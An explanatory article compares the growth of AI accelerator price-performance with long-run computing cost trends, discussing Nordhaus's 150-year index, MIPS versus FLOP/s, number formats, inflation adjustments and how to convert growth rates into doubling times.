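# Is AI hardware getting cheaper more slowly than computing did historically?

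## What does price-performance measure, and how can growth rates be compared?

Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. When it doubles, the same calculation costs half as much. Price-performance has grown for more than a century, from mechanical adding machines through mainframes to personal computers, and economists and engineers have compiled long series of speeds and prices to measure this growth. Since about 2006, researchers have also measured it for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most artificial intelligence now runs, and for competing chips that do the same work. They estimate a doubling time, the number of years price-performance takes to double, of roughly 1.7 to 2.5 years. Whether that is slower than in the past depends on which historical period is used for comparison and on how operations and prices are defined in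 each series.

Computation can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI models and hardware, compared two chips from the American company Nvidia: the P100, launched in 2016, and the GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, but it is about 200 times as fast on Epoch AI's measure, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing speed.

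The growth rate of price-performance determines how much computation a fixed budget will buy in later years. A laboratory that spends the same sum every year can buy 16 times as much speed after a decade if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, and 59 times as much if it doubles every 1.7 years. But AI budgets have grown. The computation used to train AI models has increased 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that increase to higher spending. In a separate breakdown of large training runs since 2018, Epoch AI found that hardware speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. More chips and longer runs cost more money, so they could not keep growing like this on a flat budget. Better hardware can provide more computation on a flat budget, but the 1.41-fold rise in speed overstates the improvement in price-performance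 because the faster chips also cost more.

### What counts as speed

Most of the older series measure speed in instructions per second. An instruction is a single command to a processor, such as to add two numbers or move one to another place in memory. The usual unit is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. For a simple processor, it equals the clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles per instruction, divided by a million. A processor that runs at 100 million cycles per second and needs two cycles per instruction therefore achieves 50 MIPS. MIPS is an imperfect measure because instructions differ in how much they do. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), the main long-run study of the subject, notes that the most careful MIPS figures weighted instructions by how often each one came up in computer centres' own records.

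The speed of AI hardware is measured in a different unit, FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number can have a fractional part and a very wide range of sizes, and an operation is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. (FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of computation, not a speed.) A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion operations per second. MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because moving a number around in memory is an instruction but not a floating-point operation, while a single instruction on a modern chip can trigger many floating-point operations at once. Measured performance can therefore grow at different rates in the two units, even for the same machines.

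GPUs are good at the second kind of work. A central processing unit (CPU) works through a few streams of varied instructions, while a GPU applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. This was originally used to draw images, but AI needs much the same thing because its central operations reduce to multiplying matrices and vectors (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). An AI accelerator is any chip designed or adapted for this arithmetic, such as a datacenter GPU or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Since 2017, Nvidia's datacenter chips have also contained matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. In one clock tick, the first version could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third. That takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, each counted as two operations, for a total of 128 operations per tick.

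A chip's operations per second also depend on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits (FP64), while AI work has moved from 32 bits (FP32) to 16 and lately to 8 and 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and need smaller circuits. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed, though this is only approximate. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the top speed of Nvidia's B300, a chip from 2025, at 2,250 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 4,500 with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 with 4-bit numbers, so the step from 8 to 4 bits raises the speed by a factor of 3.1. The same chip at the same price has at least three price-performances, and a series that switched to shorter formats over the years would mix gains from better hardware with gains from shorter numbers. Most authors therefore fix the format. Epoch AI's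 2026 series instead multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, which cancels the gain from shorter numbers wherever the rule of thumb holds.

All of these figures are peak speeds, the highest that the specification allows. Real programs run slower because processors wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips. The standard measure of this gap is model FLOPs utilization, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines as the operations per second that a model's own computation uses, divided by the combined peak of all the chips involved. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports that, in a family of Romanian language models running on Nvidia's H100, the mid-sized models reached about half of peak and the smallest only about an eighth, even though the smallest processed the most text per second.

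Even with a gap this large between peak and delivered speed, peak figures are mostly adequate for comparing growth rates. If programs always ran at 30 percent of peak, the two speeds would grow at the same rate. Only a change in utilization distorts the trend, and the evidence for such a change is thin. In its breakdown of training runs, Epoch AI had utilization figures for just 22 models and found a rise of about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.0 (no change) to 1.2. If the rise is real, peak figures somewhat understate recent progress in delivered speed. The rise could not continue for long, since utilization cannot exceed 100 percent.

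The harder problem is that the historical series often measure something other than peak speed. For recent decades, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of real tasks. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) used benchmarks for CPUs but specification-sheet FLOP/s for GPUs. Anyone who compares AI chips with earlier computers is therefore likely to be comparing peak speed with speed on real tasks, and has to assume that the ratio between the two stayed roughly constant.

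### What counts as the price

The simplest price to use is the chip's purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides peak 32-bit FLOP/s by that price in 2024 dollars, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings. Other measures of cost are just as defensible, including the price of a whole server, the price of an hour's rental from a cloud provider, and the cost of owning a machine. Nordhaus estimated the cost of ownership by spreading interest and depreciation over the machine's working hours and adding operating costs where they were substantial.

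Even "purchase price" is ambiguous when the largest users design their own chips. Nvidia sells to outsiders, so its prices include its profit margin. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their accelerators for their own datacenters. For these chips, Epoch AI's 2026 series uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the chips' price-performance look better, because an outside buyer would probably pay more.

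As with utilization, leaving out electricity does not change the growth rate if electricity stays a constant share of total cost. A constant profit margin does not affect the growth rate either, but a rising margin makes price-performance grow more slowly for the buyer than the engineering alone would imply.

Studies also differ in how they treat inflation. Coyle and Hampton adjust for it with the price index for the whole economy, and Our World in Data uses consumer prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave their prices in current dollars so that readers can choose. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI finds growth of 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in current dollars, or doubling times of 1.7 and 1.9 years. This difference is modest compared with the others, though it would be larger in a decade of high inflation such as the 1970s.

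### Moore's law counts transistors

Moore's law is a claim about how many transistors and other components manufacturers put on a chip, though people often use it as shorthand for all of this progress. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made the claim in a magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He explained that putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the packaging, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component starts to rise again. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), Moore, by then at Intel, expected the pace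 to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Most people now mean this two-year version when they refer to Moore's law.

In the 1965 article, Moore also predicted that the manufacturing cost of a component would fall to a tenth within five years, which is a halving every 18 months. The number of components was doubling every 12 months, so he expected cost to fall more slowly than the count was rising. His forecast was for the cost of a component, not of a computation.

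Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but speed also depends on how fast those components can run. For decades engineers could run smaller transistors faster without using more power per unit of chip area. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, and Coyle and Hampton date its end to around 2004. Performance has grown both faster and slower than Moore's law. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. He took Moore's revised forecast to be a doubling every 18 months, but Moore wrote two years, which if anything makes the gap wider. Coyle and Hampton found that CPU performance from about 2000 onward grew more slowly than Moore's law in every period they examined. Knowing that AI chips are "beating" or "missing" Moore's law is therefore not enough to tell whether they are improving faster or slower than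 computers used to.

### Putting growth rates on one scale

Suppose price-performance multiplies by a factor g every year, so that growth of 41 percent a year means g = 1.41. After t years it has multiplied by g^t. Setting g^T = 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln g

The time to grow tenfold (one order of magnitude) is 1 / log10 g years, which is always 3.32 times the doubling time.

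Researchers usually estimate g by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each machine's price-performance against its release year. The slope, β, is a logarithmic rate, and its meaning depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, g = e^β and the doubling time is ln 2 / β, or about 0.693 / β. With base-10 logarithms, g = 10^β, the doubling time is about 0.301 / β, and β is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year.

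What authors then print is a matter of taste. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert the slope back into an ordinary percentage. Nordhaus prints the natural-log slope as if it were a percentage, with a footnote to warn readers. Coyle and Hampton do the same with base-10 slopes. All three kinds of number can appear as "percent per year", and they mean very different things:

| Rate as printed | Growth factor g | Doubling time (years) | Years per factor of ten | Gain over ten years |
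|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent, ordinary | 1.60 | 1.47 | 4.90 | 110-fold |
| 60 percent, natural log (β = 0.60) | 1.82 | 1.16 | 3.84 | 403-fold |
| 14 percent, base-10 log (β = 0.14) | 1.38 | 2.15 | 7.14 | 25-fold |
| Doubling every two years | 1.41 | 2.00 | 6.64 | 32-fold |

Confusing the first two rows produces an error of almost a factor of four over a decade. The difference hardly matters at low growth rates, since 3 percent a year is nearly the same in natural logs as in ordinary terms, but computing is one of the few subjects where growth is fast enough for it to matter. For personal computers between 1992 and 2002, Nordhaus gives both a natural-log rate of 0.62 for computations per second per constant dollar and the equivalent ordinary rate of 85.9 percent.

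The same change gives different percentages when reported as a fall in price and as a gain in performance per dollar. If the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by 50 percent, the same dollar buys twice as much, so price-performance rises by 100 percent. A price fall of 20 percent is a gain of 25 percent, and a fall of 90 percent is a gain of 900 percent. In general, a fall by a fraction f multiplies price-performance by 1 / (1 − f). Economists tend to report the fall and engineers the gain, which makes the engineers' figures look more impressive even when the two agree. Logarithmic rates are preferable because the fall and the gain then differ only in sign. Halving the price is a natural-log rate of −0.693, and doubling price-performance is +0.693.

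Both traps apply to Coyle and Hampton's result for GPUs. They report that the cost of GPU computation fell by about 14 percent a year up to 2015, but this figure is a yearly drop of 0.14 in the base-10 logarithm of the cost. Price-performance therefore grew 38 percent a year and doubled in a little over two years. If the 14 percent were an ordinary price fall, price-performance would have grown 16 percent a year and doubled every 4.6 years, which is very slow by computing's standards.

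Coyle and Hampton do not state the base of the logarithm in their GPU equation, but another study of the same data shows that it is 10. In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a single line to the 470 GPUs that Coyle and Hampton later used, and got a slope of 0.122 orders of magnitude a year from 2006 to 2021. That lies between Coyle and Hampton's slopes of 0.14 for the years up to 2015 and 0.08 for the years after, as it should if all three are base-10 slopes. If theirs were natural-log slopes, both would convert to less than 0.07 orders of magnitude a year, and a single line through the same chips could not be nearly twice as steep.

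## What did Nordhaus find over 150 years of computing?

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, set out to compare the personal computers of 2006 with the clerks who did sums by hand in 1850. He needed a speed and a price for the devices in between, and found at least minimal figures for 253 of them. No single test suits them all, because an adding machine from 1905 can't play chess and people bought computers in 2006 to do much more than add. Nordhaus therefore used different tests for different periods and joined them into one index of computations per second.

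Nordhaus rated every device against hand calculation, which scores one on this index. As a rough guide, a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two of them in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. One unit does not mean one sum per second, which would be far too fast for a person.

### From addition time to benchmarks

Almost all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so their ratings depend mainly on addition time. If a machine could not multiply, Nordhaus assumed its operator multiplied by repeated addition. Some evidence on speed comes from manufacturers. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company reported that a clerk who took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand took a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which is six times as fast.

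Speed also depended on the operator's skill. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120 seconds. From this, Nordhaus estimated that a champion with an abacus was about 4.5 times as fast as someone calculating by hand. But the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required being only about 10 percent faster than calculating by hand.

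Addition time doesn't reflect memory or the size of the numbers that a machine can handle, so Nordhaus used a formula that accounts for both, by Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under this formula, a machine does more computing when its next state is harder to predict. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, defined computing power in bits per second as log2 N / t, where N is the number of equally likely states that a machine can move to next and t is the time the move takes. For example, in one microsecond the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research, could carry out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast internal stores) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That gives 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits per microsecond. Moravec's final figure was about a third of this, mainly because different sequences of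 instructions can have the same outcome.

The version that Nordhaus used needs only a few facts about each machine, and they are available for virtually every computer since 1940:

computer power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The denominator is the average time per operation for a machine that does seven additions for every multiplication. For the clerk who needs 7 seconds to add and 80 to multiply, it is about 16 seconds. The numerator is a rough count of the bits of information in each operation. Log2(memory) is the number of bits needed to pick out one place in memory. The word length is the number of bits in each number the machine works on, and the formula uses half of it. The constant 6 seems to stand for the choice of instruction, since picking one of the 32 instructions that Moravec assumed takes five bits.

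Speed counts for much more than memory in this formula. With 32-bit words and a memory size of 1,024, the numerator is 32. Doubling the memory raises it to 33, a gain of 3 percent, whereas halving both the addition and multiplication times doubles the rating.

For most computers from the mid-1940s to the early 1970s, Nordhaus relied on a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. Knight also counted the time a computer spends on input and output, and he based his weights on real work. He recorded how often 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs called for additions, multiplications, divisions and logic instructions on IBM machines. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of the study, summarised Knight's formula as:

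computer power ≈ 10^6 × {[(word length − 7) × memory] / [calculation time + input-output time]}^(1/2)

The 2007 article omits the square root. With the square root, doubling a computer's memory raises its rating by 41 percent, compared with a few percent at most in Moravec's formula for a machine of that era. The two formulas can therefore give different estimates of how much better one machine is than another, even when they show the same trend.

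By the 1980s a MIPS rating had become a comparison with a reference machine, the VAX 11-780. This Digital Equipment Corporation computer rates exactly 1 MIPS by convention. To rate another computer, testers ran a short program called Dhrystone on it and divided its score by the VAX's score of about 1,700. Nordhaus estimated that the VAX had about 150 million times the power of hand calculation, so modern ratings can be converted into multiples of what a clerk could do by hand in 1850. A computer that ran Dhrystone 1,000 times as fast as the VAX would have about 150 billion units of computer power.

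For machines from 1993 onward, Nordhaus used benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). The 2000 edition included file compression, a chess program, a compiler, weather modelling and a nuclear physics calculation. The index therefore measures addition for the earliest machines and a mix of complex tasks for the latest, and its growth depends partly on the factors used to convert between measures.

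The data are much better after 1945 than before. For the first electronic computers, Nordhaus used US Army technical manuals and Knight's studies. For later ones, up to 2003, he used McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, a table of machines with their speeds and prices. For the years before 1940, he and a research assistant, Eric Weese, had to search historical sources. They found figures for 32 technologies, but Nordhaus considered only 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates of the same early machine's performance differed by as much as a factor of three.

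A threefold error matters for the pre-war trend, though it is negligible next to a total gain in the trillions. If the whole error fell at one end of the 95 years from 1850 to 1945, it would shift the annual growth rate by 1.2 percentage points, and Nordhaus's pre-war rates are only about 1 to 5 percent.

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimated that calculating speed rose a thousandfold over manual methods from 1900 to 1940. Nordhaus started from Moravec's data, found little documentation and some errors, and went back to the original sources. In his final article, he concluded that even the best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. His figure is more credible because he checked the sources, but it is still rough because there were so few reliable machines.

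### The cost of a computation

Nordhaus's price is the hourly cost of owning and running a machine. He set the yearly capital cost at 20 percent of the purchase price, with 10 percent for real interest and 10 percent for depreciation, and spread it over 2,000 hours of use, roughly a working year in an office. A $1,000 computer therefore has a capital cost of $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. He then added operating costs and adjusted for inflation with the GDP price index.

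The cost of hand calculation is the clerk's wages. At one computation per second, a million computations take 278 hours. Nordhaus priced the million at $458 in 2006 dollars, which implies a wage of $1.65 an hour.

Ten percent depreciation looks low for computers, which lose their value quickly. Nordhaus had earlier assumed 30 percent in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the first version discussed here, and 20 percent in the 2002 version. But the choice has little effect on growth rates, because moving from 30 to 10 percent halves every machine's annual capital cost, from 40 to 20 percent of its price.

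Nordhaus's rate of decline would be too high if later machines lost value faster than earlier ones. This seems likely, since an adding machine could stay in service much longer than a personal computer. If the true capital cost rose from 20 to 40 percent of the price over 50 years, for example, his rate would be too high by 1.4 percentage points a year. That error is small compared with the declines of 20 to 75 percent a year that he found for the decades after 1945.

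### Growth before and after 1944

Between 1850 and 2006, the real cost of a million computations fell from about $500 to about $6 × 10^-11, a factor of roughly seven trillion. Speed rose by a factor of about two trillion. Cost fell by more than speed rose because, on Nordhaus's assumptions, an hour of computer time in 2006 cost less than 50 cents, which was less than a third of the clerk's hourly wage. Measured against wages, which rose a great deal, computation became 73 trillion times cheaper.

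Over the 156 years, the real cost of computing fell at a natural-log rate of 19.1 percent a year, so price-performance doubled every 3.6 years on average. This average is not very useful because progress was slow for the first century and very fast afterwards. Nordhaus found that a break in the trend in 1944 fit the data best, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Before the break, the gains were around 3 percent a year, which he thought was probably close to productivity growth across the economy. Around the time of the break, engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs.

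To estimate a rate for each decade, Nordhaus fitted a spline to the logarithm of real cost for 235 machines. A spline of this kind is a chain of straight lines that meet at fixed dates, here 1945 and every tenth year after it up to 1995. The slope of each line is the natural-log rate for that period:

| Period | Yearly fall in real cost (natural log, percent) | Yearly growth in price-performance (ordinary percent) | Doubling time (years) |
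|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 57 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 53 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 44 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 24 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 110 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 84 | 1.1 |

Before 1945, price-performance improved by an estimated 0.6 percent a year, with a standard error of 1.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Over the six later periods, it rose by a factor of about 2.8 trillion, so all but a factor of two or three of the total gain came after 1945. Costs began falling rapidly with vacuum tubes, two decades before Moore wrote about integrated circuits.

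Nordhaus also gave a simpler summary, with costs falling 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after 1980. These are also natural-log rates, equivalent to doubling times of 1.9 and 1.1 years. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reported a similar pattern, with computer power doubling every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. This similarity is weaker support than it looks because Nordhaus began with Moravec's data.

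I would trust the two-period summary more than the individual decades.

The spline regression estimates how much the slope changes at each date. Only the accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are clearly real, each more than six times its standard error. The slowdown in 1975 is borderline, at 1.9 standard errors. The changes in 1955, 1965 and 1995 are too small to distinguish from zero, so the data do not establish that progress slowed after 1995.

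The decade rates also changed between versions of the study. In the 2001 version, which used 107 devices, Nordhaus found the slowest progress in the 1960s, at a natural-log rate of 19 percent a year. In the 2002 version, which used 187 devices, the 1960s and 1970s were almost equally slow, at 26 and 25 percent. In the 2007 article, the slowest period is 1975 to 1985. Part of the difference arises because the earlier versions let the slope change in 1940, 1950 and so on, while the 2007 article let it change in the middle of each decade. In every version, costs fell quickly from the 1940s, more slowly for a decade or two between 1960 and 1985, and then faster than ever.

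Nordhaus could not determine when or why the slowdown happened. The mix of machines may have contributed to it. In the 2002 version, his representative computer for 1970 cost about $790,000 in 1996 dollars, while the one for 1980 cost about $41,000 and was about a third as fast. A growth rate for the 1970s therefore compares mainframes with much smaller machines, including the first personal computers. Nordhaus also left then-recent supercomputers out of the calculations. They were poor value on speed alone. He estimated that IBM's Blue Horizon, with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell personal computer.

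### Checks on the index

An index that links so many different measures could become very inaccurate. To check this, Nordhaus had a colleague, Ray Fair, run a small program on a Dell computer with a 1.7 GHz processor. The computer did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Using these times in Moravec's formula, Nordhaus calculated that the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation. The index gave 410 billion for the same machine.

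Such a close match rules out a large cumulative error in the conversion factors, at least for simple arithmetic. But the test compares only the start and end of the period. If the index grew too slowly in one decade and too quickly in the next, the errors would cancel and go undetected, so the test does little to confirm the rates in the table.

Comparisons with other benchmarks test the growth rates more directly, but only for the 1990s. Nordhaus and Weese looked at 30 personal computers from December 1998 to November 1999. Performance per constant dollar grew at a natural-log rate of 38 percent a year on SYSmark98, a test based on office programs, and 24 percent on WorldBench, a similar test from *PC World* magazine. Eleven months is too short to conclude much, and the standard errors are around 20 percentage points. For seven machines from the mid-1990s, the rates were almost identical,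 at 66 percent on WorldBench and 67 percent on SPEC.

The most informative comparison is from 1992 to 2002, when WorldBench performance per constant dollar grew 52 percent a year and Nordhaus's index grew 62 percent. The standard errors are only 2 and 3 points, and the doubling times are 1.3 and 1.1 years. Over the decade, the index improved about 2.7 times as much as WorldBench, so someone who mainly used office software gained less than the index implies.

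Nordhaus nevertheless thought the index was more likely to understate progress over the long run. An index based only on addition would have grown at about the same rate, at least up to 1978. But the tasks computers did in 2006 were impossible a century earlier at any price, so an index based on those tasks would have shown an even larger fall in cost. This is a reasonable argument about the value of computers, but it matters less for the cost of arithmetic, which the AI hardware series measure.

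Nordhaus's results differ most from official statistics. From 1969 to 2004, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for computers and peripherals fell 18.7 percent a year relative to the GDP price index, according to the table in Nordhaus's article, though his text gives 23 percent. His own index fell 50.7 percent a year from 1969 to 2005. Over 35 years, computers would become about 700 times cheaper at the official rate in the table, compared with about 50 million times for computation at Nordhaus's rate.

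The official index is a hedonic price index. Statisticians use regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a computer, such as its memory or hard disk size, adds to the price, and then remove the effect of improved characteristics from the price change. Nordhaus's first explanation for the gap is that these characteristics are mostly components, whereas his index measures completed tasks. If component prices do not reflect how much the components contribute to performance, a hedonic index will understate the improvement.

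This probably isn't the main reason. Nordhaus cites a study by Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport that used hedonic methods and found that the real price of personal computers fell 38.3 percent a year from 1989 to 1999. Another, by Paul Chwelos, used measures of performance and found a fall of 37.2 percent a year for desktop computers from 1990 to 1998. Switching from components to performance made almost no difference there.

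Nordhaus considered his other explanation more important, which was that computers increasingly do much more than compute. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, but the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk drives, ports, software, case and assembly, whose prices fall much more slowly than the price of computation. Suppose that a quarter of spending on computers goes on computation, which gets 50 percent cheaper a year, and the rest goes on parts that get 10 percent cheaper. A price index for the whole computer would then fall by about 20 percent a year, close to the official figure. Both indexes could be right, because they measure the prices of different things. Official figures for chips are consistent with this explanation, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics's price index for semiconductors and related devices fell 50.5 percent a year in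 real terms from 1990 to 2004, not far from the 57.5 percent that Nordhaus found for computation from 1990 to 2002.

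## Do other long series agree with Nordhaus?

Other long series of computing speed per dollar are a closer test of Nordhaus's rates than official price indexes, which cover whole computers and so can't settle whether he had the right rates for computation. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published one such series in 2006. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) restated the 2006 results next to new ones for energy technology.

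Koh and Magee followed functions instead of devices. They sorted technologies by what they work on (matter, energy or information) and by what they do to it, such as storing, moving or transforming it. An adding machine and a supercomputer both transform information, so they belong in one series even though they share almost no parts. Any single kind of device tends to run into limits, so a study of vacuum tubes alone would show progress in computing ending, even though transistors continued it. By the same logic, AI accelerators belong in the series too, though MIPS would be an odd measure of their performance.

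For computation, Koh and Magee measured MIPS per dollar, in 2004 dollars adjusted for inflation with the GDP price index. They kept only the machines that beat everything before them. This helps because historical data have many gaps, and someone who wants only the best machine of each period doesn't need to find all the others. The rule also drops machines that were poor value, such as the supercomputers that Nordhaus had to leave out by hand. However, an error that overstates a machine's value is likely to make it a false record, which then keeps out genuine ones.

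A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these records showed speed per dollar growing 30.9 percent a year from 1890 to 2004 (95 percent confidence interval: plus or minus 2.5 points). Speed alone grew 36.8 percent a year, presumably because the fastest machines also became much more expensive.

These are probably natural-log rates. The lecture *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development* (Magee, 2010) gave the billion-fold gain in MIPS per dollar from 1965 to 2005 as about 50 percent a year, which is close to the natural-log rate of 52 percent and well below the ordinary percentage rate of 68 percent. Price-performance doubled every 2.2 years if the 30.9 percent is also a natural-log rate, or every 2.6 years if it is an ordinary percentage rate.

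Nordhaus's rates for the same 114 years average 24 percent a year in natural logs, a doubling every 2.8 years. The two series differ little after the Second World War. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended Koh and Magee's data to 2014 with figures from processor databases and hardware review sites. In the extended series, MIPS per dollar rose by 14.2 orders of magnitude in the 74 years from 1940, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey of such estimates. That is a factor of ten every 5.2 years. Nordhaus's rates from 1945 to 2006 give a factor of ten every 4.9 years.

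The two series disagree about the earlier years. AI Impacts read a gain of about 250-fold (2.4 orders of magnitude) from the earlier part of Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart, which covers 48 years. Nordhaus's estimated pre-war rate would give a gain of only about a third over the same length of time. This difference could account for most of the gap between the two long-run averages. Nordhaus is probably more accurate for these years, since he checked the figures for the early machines.

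*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) studied 28 technological domains, including computation, and found that an exponential trend fitted performance well in all of them. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists a rate of improvement for each, from 3.1 percent a year for electric motors to 65.1 percent for sending information over optical fibre. Electronic computation ranks ninth at 33.0 percent, behind technologies such as wireless communication (50.4 percent) and magnetic resonance imaging (47.5 percent). Each rate is the k in e^(kt), so 33 percent means that performance doubles every 2.1 years.

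That is much slower than the post-war rates above, which is odd because the domain's name suggests it should exclude mechanical calculators. Barry and colleagues list no period or performance metric beside the figure, so it is more useful for ranking computation against other technologies than for measuring how fast computers improved in a particular era.

### Was growth ever constant?

Koh and Magee concluded that computing had improved exponentially for more than a century, meaning at a roughly constant rate. The straight line they fitted on a log scale has an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a high R² is weak evidence that a trend is straight, since a straight line fitted to the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has an R² of 0.94. Magee's figures suggest that improvement accelerated, with growth of about 31 percent a year over the whole period and 52 percent from 1965 onward.

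Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration directly. They took Koh and Magee's six series for information technology, dropped one supercomputer from 2001 whose figures Magee confirmed were wrong, and fitted a curve that can bend either way:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and λ sets how far growth departs from an exponential. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(α + βt), an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth speeds up, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. Records close together in time can lie on the same side of the trend, but a simple regression treats every point as independent, which makes its results look more certain than they are. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this and still found λ significantly below zero in all six series,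 so they rejected constant exponential growth.

A doubling time that shrinks by the same amount each year must reach zero. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it was four years in 1900 and one year in 2000. It would be five months by 2020 and zero in 2033, when the formula gives infinite performance. That is physically impossible, so if this curve describes the past correctly, the trend must break before the date it predicts. The estimated dates were too uncertain to be useful.

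Nagy and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, a two-piece exponential. It has one constant growth rate up to some year and another afterwards, much like Nordhaus's break in 1944. They estimated the break year from the data instead of choosing it by eye. Like the accelerating curve, the two-piece exponential fit all six series better than a single exponential did. On a score that penalises extra parameters, it did slightly better than the accelerating curve in five of the six, but the margins were too small to show which model is better.

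A smooth curve that steepens gradually and two straight lines joined at a kink fit about equally well because they run close together over the observed period, and the scatter in the records hides the remaining difference. They diverge quickly after the last observation. The two-piece version implies that computing will keep improving at its recent rate, but it doesn't explain why there should be only two pieces. Nagy and colleagues warned that it would probably predict badly, since a trend that has changed once can change again.

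Their result is good evidence that growth was faster late in the period than early on. If Nordhaus is right that there was almost no progress before the war, the acceleration was even sharper than in these data. But the test reveals much less about slowdowns. A curve with negative λ can only speed up, and the two-piece version allows only one break. Neither could show the slower growth that Nordhaus found between 1960 and 1985, or a slowdown just beginning when the data ended.

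Muehlhauser and Rieber's series has a related weakness. MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years from 2000 to 2014, which seems to be faster than the average since 1940. But AI Impacts noticed what looked like a sharp decline in the last few years of the data, which a single average for those 14 years doesn't show.

### Instructions and floating-point operations

All these rates are for MIPS or something close to it, whereas the speed of AI hardware is in FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to simulate a human brain on a computer, estimated growth in both units. They used McCallum's table and converted the prices to 2007 dollars. AI Impacts report the results:

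| Metric | Years per factor of ten (95 percent interval) | Doubling time (years) | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS per dollar | 5.6 (5.3 to 5.9) | 1.7 | 61-fold |
| FLOPS per dollar | 7.7 (6.5 to 9.2) | 2.3 | 20-fold |

The rate for MIPS is a little slower than Nordhaus's for the post-war period. The pattern over time is similar. Growth was slower in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a factor of ten every 3.5 years.

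The rate for floating-point arithmetic is clearly slower, and the two intervals do not overlap. Sandberg and Bostrom found that a machine's FLOPS rose roughly as its MIPS to the power of 0.89, so a machine with ten times the MIPS would have about 7.8 times the FLOPS. This probably explains less than half of the gap. To explain all of it, MIPS would have had to rise about 2.8-fold every year, far faster than in any of these series. The rest may come from differences between the two samples, since not every machine has a figure in both units.

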